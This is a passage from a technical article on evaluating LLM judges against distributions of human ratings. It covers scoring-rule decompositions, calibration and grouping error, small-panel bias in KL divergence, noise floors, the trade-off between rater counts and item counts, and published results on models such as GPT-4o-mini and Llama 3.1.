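Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, prove this three-way split for every strictly proper scoring rule. In their example, two models both give a probability of 0.9 to the same four items, but the first gives 0.3 to the remaining four and the second gives 0.4. The calibration part is 0.090 for the first model and 0.056 for the second. The grouping part is 0.108 for both because it depends only on which items a model gives the same probability.

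The split doesn't hold for total variation distance. Judge A's *q* is 0.24 from *r*, and *r* is on average 0.15 from *p*, but the average distance from *q* to *p* is 0.24, not the sum of 0.39.

Calibration error against the ratings uses the absolute difference between the same *r* and *q*. With two options, if the calibration error is *e*, the average KL divergence is at least 2*e*² (Pinsker's inequality). Judge A's error is 0.24, so its average KL divergence is at least 0.115. With three or more options the link is looser, because the items in a group must share the whole predicted distribution. A judge can be calibrated for each option separately and still have a calibration part above zero.

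The human entropy is a floor only for a judge that sees nothing but the item. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) extends the identity to further levels of information. If a 60/40 split comes from two groups that are each unanimous, a judge that knew each rater's group could predict every rating, and the entropy would fall from 0.673 to zero.

### The squared-error version

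For a yes/no question, the same steps give

average (*p* − *q*)² = average (*r* − *q*)² + average (*p* − *r*)².

Judge A's squared error is 0.0576 + 0.0225 = 0.0801. Judge B's error is just the second term, 0.0225, and Judge D's is 0.0113, all of it from calibration.

Weather forecasters have used a close relative of this formula since 1973, when the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms. If *p̄* is the share of "acceptable" ratings over all items (the base rate), then

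Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where reliability is the average of (*r* − *q*)², resolution is the average of (*r* − *p̄*)², and uncertainty is *p̄*(1 − *p̄*). Despite its name, a low reliability term is good. Resolution measures how far the ratings in the judge's groups differ from the base rate, so a high value is good. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper score splits in this way, including the logarithmic score behind cross-entropy.

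Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives an easier way to read the three terms, using the scores of three sets of predictions: the judge's own predictions, a recalibrated version that replaces each *q* with its *r*, and the base rate for every item. Reliability is the judge's score minus the recalibrated score. Resolution is the base rate's score minus the recalibrated score, and uncertainty is the base rate's score.

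In the worked example, recalibrating Judge A turns it into Judge B, which always predicts the base rate, and recalibrating Judge D turns it into Judge C. Judge A's reliability term is therefore its Brier score minus Judge B's, 0.2451 − 0.1875 = 0.0576. Subtracting their cross-entropies in the same way gives Judge A's calibration part, 1.159 − 0.562 = 0.597. Neither calculation uses *p*, so one rating per item is enough to estimate the calibration part. Estimating the grouping part requires several ratings per item or other information about how the items differ.

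### Why "uncertainty" is not irreducible

Murphy's uncertainty term looks like the part of the score that no judge could avoid, but Judge C's Brier score is 0.165, which is below the uncertainty of 0.1875. The term combines two kinds of variation:

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average *p*(1 − *p*) + average (*p* − *p̄*)²,

or 0.1875 = 0.165 + 0.0225. The 0.165 is disagreement among people about the same item, which no judge can predict from the item alone. The 0.0225 is variation between items, which Judge C predicts in full.

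Kohli adapts Murphy's formula to rating distributions by comparing *q* with the human frequencies instead of single ratings. This removes the disagreement within items, so the uncertainty term measures only the variation between items, which is 0.0225 for each option in the worked example. Kohli is wrong to call this term "irreducible", because a perfect judge has a resolution equal to the whole term and a score of zero. Kohli's best model already recovered about 70% of it. Uncertainty minus resolution is the grouping part, which shows how much a judge could still gain by telling items apart.

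### What recalibration can fix

Recalibration replaces each prediction with some function of that prediction. The best possible function, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado explain, replaces *q* with *r*, which removes the calibration part and leaves the grouping part unchanged. Judge A's KL divergence would fall from 0.660 to 0.063, and no recalibration could lower it further. Judge D's would fall to zero, even though Judge D has 50% accuracy and Judge A has 100%.

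Temperature scaling can't make Judge D's correction, because it never moves a probability across 0.5. A method that both rescales the predictions and shifts them all towards one option could, since the two steps together can turn 0.45 into 0.60 and leave 0.90 unchanged.

Recalibration can also do harm. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) notes that a correction can increase the grouping loss if it gives different predictions the same value. Replacing all of Judge D's predictions with 0.75 would reduce its calibration error from 0.075 to zero but raise its KL divergence from 0.023 to 0.063.

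Evaluators often require recalibration to keep the predictions in the same order, which limits the errors it can correct. Suppose a judge gives 0.60 to the easy items and 0.90 to the contested ones. Its KL divergence is 0.269, all of it in the calibration part, because its predictions separate the two kinds of item. Removing that divergence would require swapping the two predictions, which would reverse their order. The best correction that preserves the order gives 0.75 to every item and leaves a divergence of 0.063.

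The identity assumes that many items share each prediction. If every prediction is different, the reliability term equals the whole score and the split is useless, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). Binning the predictions solves this problem but distorts both the calibration part and the grouping part. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux prove in *Beyond calibration* (2022) that merging items with different predictions makes the grouping part too large.

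Binned terms also don't add up exactly to the original score, because the calculation replaces each prediction with its bin's average. Siegert's subtraction avoids this. The evaluator fits a recalibration on one set of items, applies it to another, and counts the improvement in score as the calibration part. The rest of the score is the grouping part plus any miscalibration that the recalibration didn't remove.

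### Finding the grouping part

Judge B has perfect accuracy and calibration, yet its predicted probabilities are wrong for every item. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a classifier with the same properties. Accuracy and calibration error together therefore can't establish that a judge's probabilities are right for individual items.

They propose splitting the items that share a prediction by some other feature. Suppose Judge B's items come from two equally common topics, and 85% of ratings are "acceptable" in one and 65% in the other. Judge B predicts 75% for both, so it is off by 0.10 in each topic, and the grouping part of its squared error must be at least 0.01. The true value is higher, at 0.0225, because each topic still mixes easy and contested items. A feature that separated those items better would bring the lower bound closer to the true value, while a feature unrelated to how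 people rate would give a lower bound of zero.

The same information can be used to correct the judge. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) deals with judges that compare two answers, and describes their known biases as failures of multicalibration, which requires a judge to be calibrated within each of many identifiable groups of items as well as overall. Its correction reduced these biases on five datasets and improved the judge's performance. Because such a method uses the item as well as the prediction, it can reduce the grouping part, but only for differences the chosen groups capture.

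Johnson and colleagues' method of using pairs of ratings doesn't require item features, and it can also show the error as a rate of disagreement. If Judge B were right about every item, two people would disagree 37.5% of the time, but they actually disagree 33% of the time. In *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020) also test whether predicted disagreement is calibrated, using medical images labelled by several experts.

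### Accuracy and KL divergence

Accuracy is not a term in the identity, because it depends only on which side of a boundary *q* falls. It is still connected to KL divergence in one direction, because a wrong verdict implies a minimum divergence. On a yes/no question, the divergence of a wrong verdict is smallest when the judge's probability is just past 0.5. The KL divergence is then at least 0.020 on a 60/40 item and 0.368 on a 90/10 item.

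A low average KL divergence therefore limits how many clear items a judge can get wrong. With Judge D's average of 0.023, wrong verdicts on 90/10 items can make up at most about 6% of the dataset. But if every item were split 60/40, a judge could have the same average and get them all wrong. High accuracy does not limit KL divergence, as Judge A shows.

Accuracy and KL divergence can be only weakly connected. Across Kohli's training methods, accuracy stayed between 76% and 78%, while KL divergence ranged from 0.136 to 0.226.

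### Does the judge know which items are contested?

Entropy correlation tests whether the judge is less certain about the items on which people are more divided. The evaluator computes the entropy of the judge's prediction and of the human ratings for each item, then correlates the two across items. Ni and colleagues use a similar measure for yes/no questions, with the variances *q*(1 − *q*) and *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) in place of the entropies.

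Judges C and D both have a correlation of 1, even though D favours the wrong option on every contested item. The judge that swaps 0.60 and 0.90 has a correlation of −1. Judges A and B each have the same entropy for every item, so their correlations are undefined, and small random variations in their predictions would put the correlations near zero.

Ni and colleagues describe a second error that correlation can miss. If 40% of people choose an option on one item and 50% on another, and a model predicts 10% and 20%, the correlation is perfect but the model greatly underestimates the disagreement. The entropy error of Baan and colleagues would reveal this, since it compares the levels of disagreement instead of their order.

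A distance can't replace the correlation either. In another of Ni and colleagues' examples, the human shares for two items are 0.33 and 0.40. The first model predicts 0.40 and 0.33, with an average error of 0.07, and the second predicts 0.15 and 0.40, with an average error of 0.09. KL divergence is also lower for the first model (0.011 versus 0.050), but only the second model gives the more contested item the higher share.

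A judge can have high resolution even when all items are equally contested, so Kohli's claim that resolution measures exactly what entropy correlation captures is too strong. For example, suppose half the responses each have a 90% acceptance rate and the other half each have a 10% rate. A judge that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 for them has high resolution, although people disagree equally about every response. Kohli expected a resolution near zero for label smoothing, which gives all training items the same target uncertainty, but measured about the same value as for ordinary training. Most of the resolution presumably came from telling entailment, neutral and contradiction apart.

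Accurate models can do poorly on this test. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight image classifiers and found rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between model uncertainty and human disagreement. On half the images in one dataset, all eight models chose the same label while the human raters were not unanimous. That figure overstates the problem, because each image had about 51 raters and one rater's mistake could break unanimity. The correlations are better evidence because they account for the amount of disagreement.

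Reporting KL divergence separately for clear and contested items also helps. Kohli's model trained on majority labels averaged 0.226, and a heavily smoothed one averaged 0.201. On the third of items where people agreed most, the majority-label model scored 0.158 and the smoothed model 0.265. On the most contested third, the majority-label model scored 0.299 and the smoothed model 0.143. The smoothed model did well on contested items because it spread its probability widely on every item.

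### Reading the scores together

In the table below, calibration error is measured against the ratings unless stated otherwise. Whether a KL divergence is high depends on the items, so it needs a reference point, such as the KL divergence of the base rate. In the worked example, that is Judge B's 0.063. Siegert warns that a base rate can be too easy to beat and recommends comparing against the best simple alternative available. For a judge that handles several tasks, that could be a separate base rate for each task.

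| Result | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy, high KL, large calibration error (Judge A) | Probabilities that are too extreme | Recalibrate on separate items and see how much KL remains; compare mean and median KL |
| High accuracy, small calibration error, KL near the base rate's (Judge B) | Similar predictions for clear and contested items | Entropy correlation; predicted and observed rates of disagreement |
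| Low accuracy, low KL (Judge D) | Wrong verdicts on close votes | Accuracy at each level of human agreement; a recalibration that can cross 0.5 |
| Small calibration error against the majority label, large error against the ratings | Training or temperature scaling on majority labels | Refit the temperature to individual ratings |
| Small calibration error overall, high KL on some kinds of item | Opposite errors that cancel in the average | Calibration error within each kind of item |
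| High entropy correlation, high KL | Contested items recognised, but with probabilities on the wrong scale or the wrong option | Accuracy, entropy error and the calibration part of KL |
| Low KL, low entropy correlation | Items that are all about equally contested, or too few raters to measure human entropy well | Spread of human entropy across items; number of raters per item |

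## Estimating the scores from few raters per item

Most figures in the worked example use the exact *p*, but a real evaluator has only the estimate *p̂*. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed rating-scale evaluations from a 2019 conference on language processing and found that 57% of the experiments collected three ratings per item. With three ratings per item, Judge C's estimated KL divergence averages about 0.184 instead of zero.

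### What a small panel adds to KL divergence

With *p̂* in place of *p*, the divergence for one item is

KL(*p̂*‖*q*) = −*H*(*p̂*) − Σₖ *p̂*(*k*) ln *q*(*k*).

Suppose the evaluator could repeat the study with many different panels of *m* raters and average the results. Since *p̂* is right on average, the second term would average to the cross-entropy, *H*(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*). Therefore

average KL(*p̂*‖*q*) = KL(*p*‖*q*) + [*H*(*p*) − average *H*(*p̂*)].

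The bracket is positive because a few raters tend to look more unanimous than the population. On a contested item, three raters all agree 28% of the time, so *p̂* has zero entropy. The other 72% of the time they split two to one, and the entropy is 0.637. The average entropy is 0.458, while the true entropy is 0.673, so the small panel adds 0.215. On a 90% item it adds 0.153, and the average over both halves is 0.184.

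There is a simple approximation. The bracket equals the average of KL(*p̂*‖*p*), which for small errors is about half the sum of (*p̂*(*k*) − *p*(*k*))² / *p*(*k*). The average squared error of each share is *p*(*k*)(1 − *p*(*k*))/*m*, so with *K* options the total comes to

(*K* − 1) / (2*m*).

For a yes/no question and three raters this gives 0.167, a little below the exact 0.184. The table shows the expected KL divergence of the four judges for different panel sizes.

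| Raters per item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.159 | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.522 |
| 3 | 0.844 | 0.247 | 0.184 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.771 | 0.175 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 0.716 | 0.119 | 0.056 | 0.079 |
| 100 | 0.665 | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Whole population | 0.660 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.023 |

Every judge's score rises by the same amount, because *q* doesn't appear in the bracket. Differences between judges are therefore right on average, even with one rater per item. Ratios between scores are still distorted. Judge A's divergence is 29 times Judge D's with the exact *p* but only four times as large with three raters. The increases cancel only if the judges rate the same items and no judge was tuned on the ratings used to score it.

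Kohli's results fit this well. He first scored his models against all 100 ChaosNLI raters, then retrained them on the frequencies among 80 raters and scored them against the other 20. By the formula, going from 100 raters to 20 should add about 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 to the KL divergence when there are three options. The KL divergence rose from 0.136 to 0.171 for the model trained on rating frequencies, and from 0.177 to 0.212 for the best smoothed model in the second test. Both rose by 0.035, so the gap between them stayed at 0.041. The two increases are identical partly by luck, since retraining also changes the scores a little.

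Subtracting (*K* − 1)/(2*m*) removes most of the bias in the worked example, leaving 0.017 with three raters. It works badly on longer scales. For a ten-point scale and three raters, the formula gives 1.5, but the true bias is about 0.2 if people only choose between two neighbouring points. No correction can be exact for every *p*, because the average of anything computed from *m* ratings is a polynomial in the probabilities *p*(*k*), and entropy isn't a polynomial.

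### The exact correction for squared error

Squared error is a polynomial of degree two, so two ratings per item are enough to correct it exactly. Summed over the options, the squared error against *p̂* averages

Σₖ (*p*(*k*) − *q*(*k*))² + (1 − Σₖ *p*(*k*)²) / *m*.

The second term is the sampling variance of *p̂*. Its unbiased estimate from the ratings of the item is

(1 − Σₖ *p̂*(*k*)²) / (*m* − 1),

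and the evaluator subtracts this from each item's squared error. The divisor is *m* − 1 because the observed frequencies again look too unanimous.

Suppose three raters split two to one in favour of "acceptable" on a contested item. Judge D's squared error is 2 × (0.667 − 0.45)² = 0.094, and the correction is (1 − 5/9)/2 = 0.222, so the corrected value is −0.128. Negative values on single items are normal. The corrected values average 0.045 over all the panels of three that could have rated the item, which equals the true squared error of 2 × 0.15². Replacing the negative values with zero would bring the bias back.

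### Which scores need repeated ratings

| Ratings per item | What the evaluator can estimate |
|---|---|
| One | Cross-entropy, Brier score, calibration error against the ratings, random-rater agreement, differences between judges in KL divergence |
| Two or more | Squared distance from *p*, how often two people disagree, the noise floor for squared error |
| Many | Absolute KL divergence, total variation distance, entropy correlation, distances for single items |

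The scores in the first row still need many items, and binning still biases calibration error upward. Having few raters distorts the scores in the last row in different ways. Using only three raters per item adds 0.19 to Judge C's total variation distance but only 0.01 to Judge A's. This cuts the difference between the two judges from 0.24 to 0.06, whereas KL divergence preserves differences between judges.

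Entropy correlation shrinks when each item has few raters. In Kohli's data, the entropy of three ratings per item correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, rising to 0.74 with ten ratings and 0.85 with twenty. A judge that reproduced the 100-rater frequencies exactly would therefore have an entropy correlation of 0.44 if it were scored against three raters per item. A published correlation of 0.4 could come from an excellent judge scored against a small panel or a mediocre one scored against a large panel.

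### Building the noise floor

The noise floor is the error that even a perfect judge would show because *p̂* comes from few raters. An evaluator needs it to know whether a judge with a KL divergence of 0.2 could still improve.

An evaluator can estimate a human benchmark by splitting each item's raters at random into a reference group and a held-out group. They score the held-out group's rating frequencies against the reference group's, as if a judge had predicted them, then average the scores over many random splits. The evaluator must score the judge against reference groups of the same size.

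This benchmark is higher than the noise floor because the held-out group also has sampling error. With *m* reference raters and *n* held-out raters, the benchmark's expected squared error is (1 − Σ *p*²)(1/*m* + 1/*n*), while a perfect judge's is (1 − Σ *p*²)/*m*. If the groups are equal in size, the benchmark is twice the floor, so a judge can beat it and still be some way from perfect. For squared error, the evaluator can calculate the floor directly by averaging the correction in the previous section. For KL, the held-out group is harder to use as a benchmark, because any option that none of its members chose has a predicted probability of zero.

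The two groups must not overlap. Baan and colleagues scored their 20-vote human benchmark against all 100 votes, including those 20. The expected squared error is then proportional to 1/20 − 1/100 = 0.04, whereas 20 fresh raters would have given 1/20 + 1/100 = 0.06. The benchmark's expected error was therefore about a third too low, which made the benchmark too strict. RoBERTa was so far from it that correcting this would not change their conclusion.

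Simulation gives a floor for any score without holding out any raters. If the judge were right, the ratings would be draws from its *q*. The evaluator therefore draws *m* simulated ratings per item from *q*, scores the judge against them, and repeats this many times. With 500 items and three ratings each, Judge B would average a KL divergence of 0.204 if its predictions were right, with a standard deviation of 0.009 between simulations. Its expected score against the real raters is 0.247, more than four standard deviations higher, so three raters per item are enough here to detect a flaw in Judge B's predictions that calibration error can't detect.

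### A panel's error in human ratings

The same arithmetic can express a judge's error as a number of human raters. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* does this for a panel of 32 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, from ten developers. Each model gave one label to each of 1,000 items from each of the three ChaosNLI tasks, and each label's share of the 32 votes served as its predicted probability.

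The matching method treats the frequencies among the 100 human raters as the truth. If *J* is the average of 1 − Σ *p̂*², then *m* independent ratings drawn from those frequencies would have an expected squared error of *J*/*m*. Setting this equal to the panel's squared error *E* gives

*m* = *J* / *E*.

On one of the premise-and-statement tasks, *J* was about 0.454 and *E* was 0.197, so the panel was equivalent to 2.30 human ratings. It was equivalent to 3.75 ratings on the other premise-and-statement task and 3.45 on the story task. The 100 ratings also have sampling error, but subtracting it with the correction above raises the three figures only to about 2.4, 3.9 and 3.6.

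In the worked example with four invented judges, *J* is 0.33, which makes Judge A worth 2.1 ratings, Judge B 7.3 and Judge D 14.7. A judge that gave the majority label a probability of 1 on every item would be worth 1.9. A judge can therefore be worth two or three ratings even if its output gives no information about which items are contested.

More models would hardly help, because they share many errors, which averaging can't remove. The researchers project that an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66 ratings. Choosing the panel's members well matters more. Replacing at most two of the five or seven most accurate models with less accurate ones that made different mistakes raised the number of ratings the panel was worth by 11% to 33%, though the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items.

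The result applies to models that vote once each, with randomness turned off. It doesn't show how many human ratings one of those models would be worth if it stated the split directly, which earlier comparisons suggest is a better way to get *q*. The result also depends on the measure. A second measure in the paper gives 4.2 to 6.5 human ratings for the same votes, but it measures how varied the judges' errors are and ignores their size. On a separate set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 was worth only 1.5 ratings by squared error.

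### Noise in the judge's distribution

An evaluator who estimates *q* by running the judge several times has sampling error in *q* as well as in *p*. Suppose the evaluator runs Judge C, the perfect judge, ten times per item. On 35% of the easy items, all ten runs return "acceptable", so the estimated probability of "not acceptable" is zero. After the evaluator adds 0.01 to each option to avoid an infinite divergence, Judge C's average KL is about 0.065, even against the exact *p*. That is slightly worse than the 0.063 Judge B, which can't tell the items apart, would score by stating 75% for every item.

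This bias doesn't cancel when judges are compared, because it depends on *q*. For squared error, estimating *q* from *R* runs adds (1 − Σ *q*²)/*R* to the score, which with ten runs is 0.002 for Judge A and 0.034 for Judge D. The bias is small for overconfident judges because their runs nearly always agree. Judge D's score rises to 0.056, which is worse than the 0.045 Judge B gets if it outputs its probabilities directly, although Judge D's true error is half as large.

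Small samples also inflate calibration error. When all ten of Judge C's runs rate a response "acceptable", the estimated probability is 100%, but only about 90% of people accept the response, so a perfectly calibrated judge looks overconfident.

For squared error, the earlier correction removes the bias exactly, with the judge's observed frequencies in place of *p̂* and *R* in place of *m*. For other scores, the evaluator has to use more runs, which cost far less than more raters. Giving every judge the same number of runs makes comparisons fairer but doesn't make them unbiased, as Judges A and D show.

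### Confidence intervals

The evaluator can get a confidence interval by resampling the items. After scoring the judge on each of *N* items, the evaluator draws *N* of them at random with replacement and averages their scores. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages is the interval. Each item keeps its own ratings, so the interval reflects the noise in the ratings as well as the choice of items.

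Resampling the difference between two judges' scores on each item is a better way to compare them, because whatever makes an item hard for both cancels out. With 500 items and one rating each, the expected difference in cross-entropy between Judges B and D is 0.041, and the 95% interval extends about 0.045 either way, so the evaluator couldn't be confident that Judge D is better. With 2,000 items the margin falls to 0.022.

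An interval around an absolute KL divergence can be misleading because resampling doesn't remove the small-panel bias. With three raters per item and thousands of items, the interval for Judge C would be narrow, around 0.184, and would exclude the true value of zero.

Resampling items also assumes that the ratings of different items are independent, which fails when the same people rate many of them. If one of three raters is unusually strict, that person shifts the ratings of every item in the same direction. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, deal with this by resampling raters too. When everyone has rated every item, the researchers draw a set of items and a set of raters, and keep each drawn rater's answers on all the drawn items. When the same small group rated a whole batch, the researchers draw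 batches first, then items and raters within each batch.

They tested the effect by simulating two models, one that copied the human distribution and one with 30% of its answers scrambled. In a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, 5,000 simulated ratings gave a p-value of 0.019 for the difference in accuracy when they drew raters separately for each item. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large if the two models were equally good.) Keeping each rater's answers together raised it to 0.045. For social media comments in batches of 20, the smallest number of ratings they tried that gave a significant difference in accuracy or KL was 500 when they ignored the batches and 2,500 when they allowed for them. The numbers they tried were far apart, so the true increase could be anywhere from 2-fold to 10-fold.

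Resampling raters requires an identifier for each rater, which many public datasets omit. It also applies the small-panel bias a second time, because redrawing from a few raters makes them look even more unanimous. Resampling is therefore safer for estimating differences in KL between judges than for estimating absolute values.

### How many raters are enough

An early estimate of how many raters each item needs came from *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2017). The paper took 180 premise-and-statement items with 1,000 ratings each and computed the label frequencies among growing random subsets of the raters. The average KL divergence between the subset and the full panel was very low by 15 or 20 raters. Whether it is low enough depends on the use. With three options, 20 raters add about 0.05 to an absolute KL, which is more than the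 0.041 difference between Kohli's two models.

Kohli's 2026 experiment shows that the number of raters needed per item depends on the score. He trained DeBERTa on label frequencies from 3 to 100 raters per item and tested it against the frequencies from all 100. The table shows how much of the improvement from replacing majority labels with 100-rater frequencies each panel size achieved.

| Raters per training item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
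|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

KL divergence levels off near 10 raters, while entropy correlation needs 20 to 50. The pattern was the same in a smaller test on chatbot safety ratings, where three raters gave 90% of the KL improvement and 62% of the entropy improvement. According to Kohli, this is because KL depends mainly on the share of the largest group, which a few raters estimate well, whereas entropy also depends on the smaller shares.

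These curves are about training labels, so they don't show that ten raters are enough to evaluate a judge. A model can average out the noise over about 2,000 training items, but noise in the test ratings directly affects an absolute score. By the approximation above, keeping the added KL below 0.01 requires 50 raters per item on a yes/no question and 200 on a five-point scale.

Kohli also found that adding a third of a vote to each of the three options before computing the frequencies made ten raters almost as good as 100 for training, with a KL of 0.137 compared with 0.136. Adding votes to the test ratings in the same way would favour judges that are too unsure. Suppose 90% of raters would choose one of two options on an item. With three raters and half a vote added to each option, the smoothed share for that option averages (2.7 + 0.5)/4 = 0.80, so a judge would score best by reporting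 0.80 instead of 0.90.

### More items or more raters

With a fixed budget, every extra rater per item means fewer items. For a score that averages over single ratings, such as cross-entropy, the variance of a judge's average is

(*b* + *w*/*m*) / *N*,

where *b* is the variance between items and *w* is the variance between ratings of the same item. If the evaluator can afford *T* = *N* × *m* ratings, this equals (*mb* + *w*)/*T*, which is smallest when *m* = 1. The advantage can be slight. For the difference between Judges B and D, 1,500 items with one rating each and 500 items with three both give a standard error of about 0.013, because *b* is tiny in that example. If each new item costs as much as *c* ratings, for instance because an expert has to write it, the best number of raters is √(*cw*/*b*), which can be well above one.

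Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for accuracy, which is harder because a majority vote isn't an average. They show that, with a large enough budget, collecting one rating per item is the most likely way to identify which of two judges with yes/no verdicts agrees more often with the population's majority. If each rater sides with that majority 60% of the time, a single rating matches it 20 percentage points more often than it doesn't, and the majority vote of three raters does so 29.6 points more often. Using three ratings per item therefore makes the measured gap between the judges 1.48 times as large, but it leaves a third as many items, which makes the standard error about √3 = 1.73 times as large. The proof covers only large budgets, but they checked nearly five billion smaller configurations numerically and found no exception.

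They list some exceptions, including expensive items and ratings whose noise favours the worse judge. They call the second case unusual, but it can easily arise when some items are more contested than others. Suppose one judge gets the majority wrong on a tenth of the items, all of them split 60/40, and another gets it wrong on a twentieth, all split 90/10. The second judge is more accurate, at 95% to the first's 90%. But against single ratings, the first judge loses only 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 points of agreement, while the second loses 0.05 × 0.8 = 4. An evaluator with one rating per item would therefore pick the first judge, however many items they collected.

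*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports using more items with real ratings. Its rankings of systems by human scores were more stable in studies with one rating per document than in studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They simulated comparisons between two models, using distributions fitted to real datasets, and varied the numbers of items and raters. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell the models apart on at least one score, and the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. Scores that use the whole distribution, such as total variation distance, gained most from extra raters, and Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise developers who use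 such scores to get more raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which uses a similar simulator, found that as many as 100 responses per item could be worthwhile.

The set-up explains part of the disagreement. In both simulators, each model gives as many answers per item as there are human raters, so adding raters also reduces the noise in the models' own distributions. A judge that outputs its *q* doesn't have this noise. *Forest vs Tree* also compares frequencies with frequencies, which works poorly when panels are small, and doesn't include cross-entropy on single ratings. The simulations are good evidence that total variation distance needs many raters, but they don't show that an evaluator needs many raters to rank judges.

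An evaluator who wants both a ranking and an absolute KL can split the rating budget. For example, one rating on each of 1,000 items would give every judge's cross-entropy and calibration error. Another 20 ratings on each of 100 of those items would give an estimate of the human entropy to subtract from the cross-entropy, along with distances for individual items. Baan and colleagues similarly recommend collecting several ratings per item for at least a small test set. The 100 items should be chosen at random, because choosing items with high disagreement would overstate the human entropy and make every judge look better than it is.

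## What the scores show when applied to real judges

Tests of real judges show the same conflicts between scores as the worked example. On one dataset, GPT-4o-mini chose the majority label for 87% of items, but its KL divergence was worse than if it had given every option equal probability. On another, training raised Llama 3.1's accuracy by 19 points but barely changed its KL divergence. Most published tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so their exact figures are weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026. The conflicts are less likely to become outdated, because they come from the scores themselves.

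### Accurate verdicts with extreme probabilities

Both results come from Chen and colleagues, who tested four models released in 2024 on four datasets. SNLI and MNLI pair a premise with a statement and have five ratings per item. SummEval contains 1-to-5 ratings of news summaries. MT-Bench contains judgments of which of two chatbot answers is better, and some of its pairs have only one rating. They took *q* from the token probabilities and put the human frequencies first in the KL divergence. They also trained the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, once on majority labels and once on rating distributions. The first table gives the KL divergence and the second the accuracy.

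| KL divergence | SNLI | MNLI | SummEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, untrained | 2.13 | 1.88 | 5.23 | 5.63 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 1.75 | 1.16 | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| Llama 3.1, untrained | 0.90 | 0.67 | 3.60 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.1, majority labels | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1, distributions | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 2.08 | 1.77 | 4.94 | 3.36 |
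| Qwen2.5, majority labels | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5, distributions | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

| Accuracy | SNLI | MNLI | SummEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, untrained | 87.0% | 84.9% | 25.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 85.5% | 84.2% | 35.2% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1, untrained | 64.9% | 70.5% | 29.5% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1, majority labels | 91.7% | 89.2% | 45.9% | 61.4% |
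| Llama 3.1, distributions | 91.8% | 89.2% | 47.8% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 83.1% | 83.5% | 22.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5, majority labels | 92.6% | 89.2% | 45.8% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5, distributions | 93.0% | 89.0% | 46.6% | 63.6% |

Among the untrained models, Llama 3.1 has the lowest accuracy but the best KL divergence on SNLI, MNLI and MT-Bench. On SNLI, GPT-4o-mini has the highest accuracy and the worst KL divergence. Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models come closer to human distributions. GPT-4o does have better KL divergence than GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 on all four datasets, but Llama 3.1's results contradict that conclusion on three of them.

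Llama's KL divergence of 0.67 on MNLI is only modestly better than the roughly 0.85 that a judge would get by giving all three options equal probability, so its low figures don't make it a good judge of disagreement. The 0.85 is an estimate based on how often MNLI's raters agree. On both SNLI and MNLI, equal probabilities give a KL divergence of ln 3 = 1.10 on a unanimous item and less on any other. The other three untrained models are above 1.10 on both datasets, assuming natural logarithms, so they do worse than equal probabilities.

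A few confident mistakes can produce an average divergence as high as GPT-4o-mini's. If all five raters choose an option that the judge gave a one-in-a-million chance, the divergence for that item is 13.8. Such mistakes on 13% of items would add 1.8 to the average, which is most of GPT-4o-mini's 2.13. Llama 3.1 was wrong on 35% of SNLI items, so it must have given much more probability to the options it rejected. The figures also depend on how the researchers filled in probabilities for options missing from the top five tokens.

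### Training on rating distributions

Majority-label training teaches a model to output the most common label. It raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on MNLI from 70.5% to 89.2% but only lowered its KL divergence from 0.67 to 0.66. The model got better at choosing the most common label, but hardly any better at predicting how often people choose the others.

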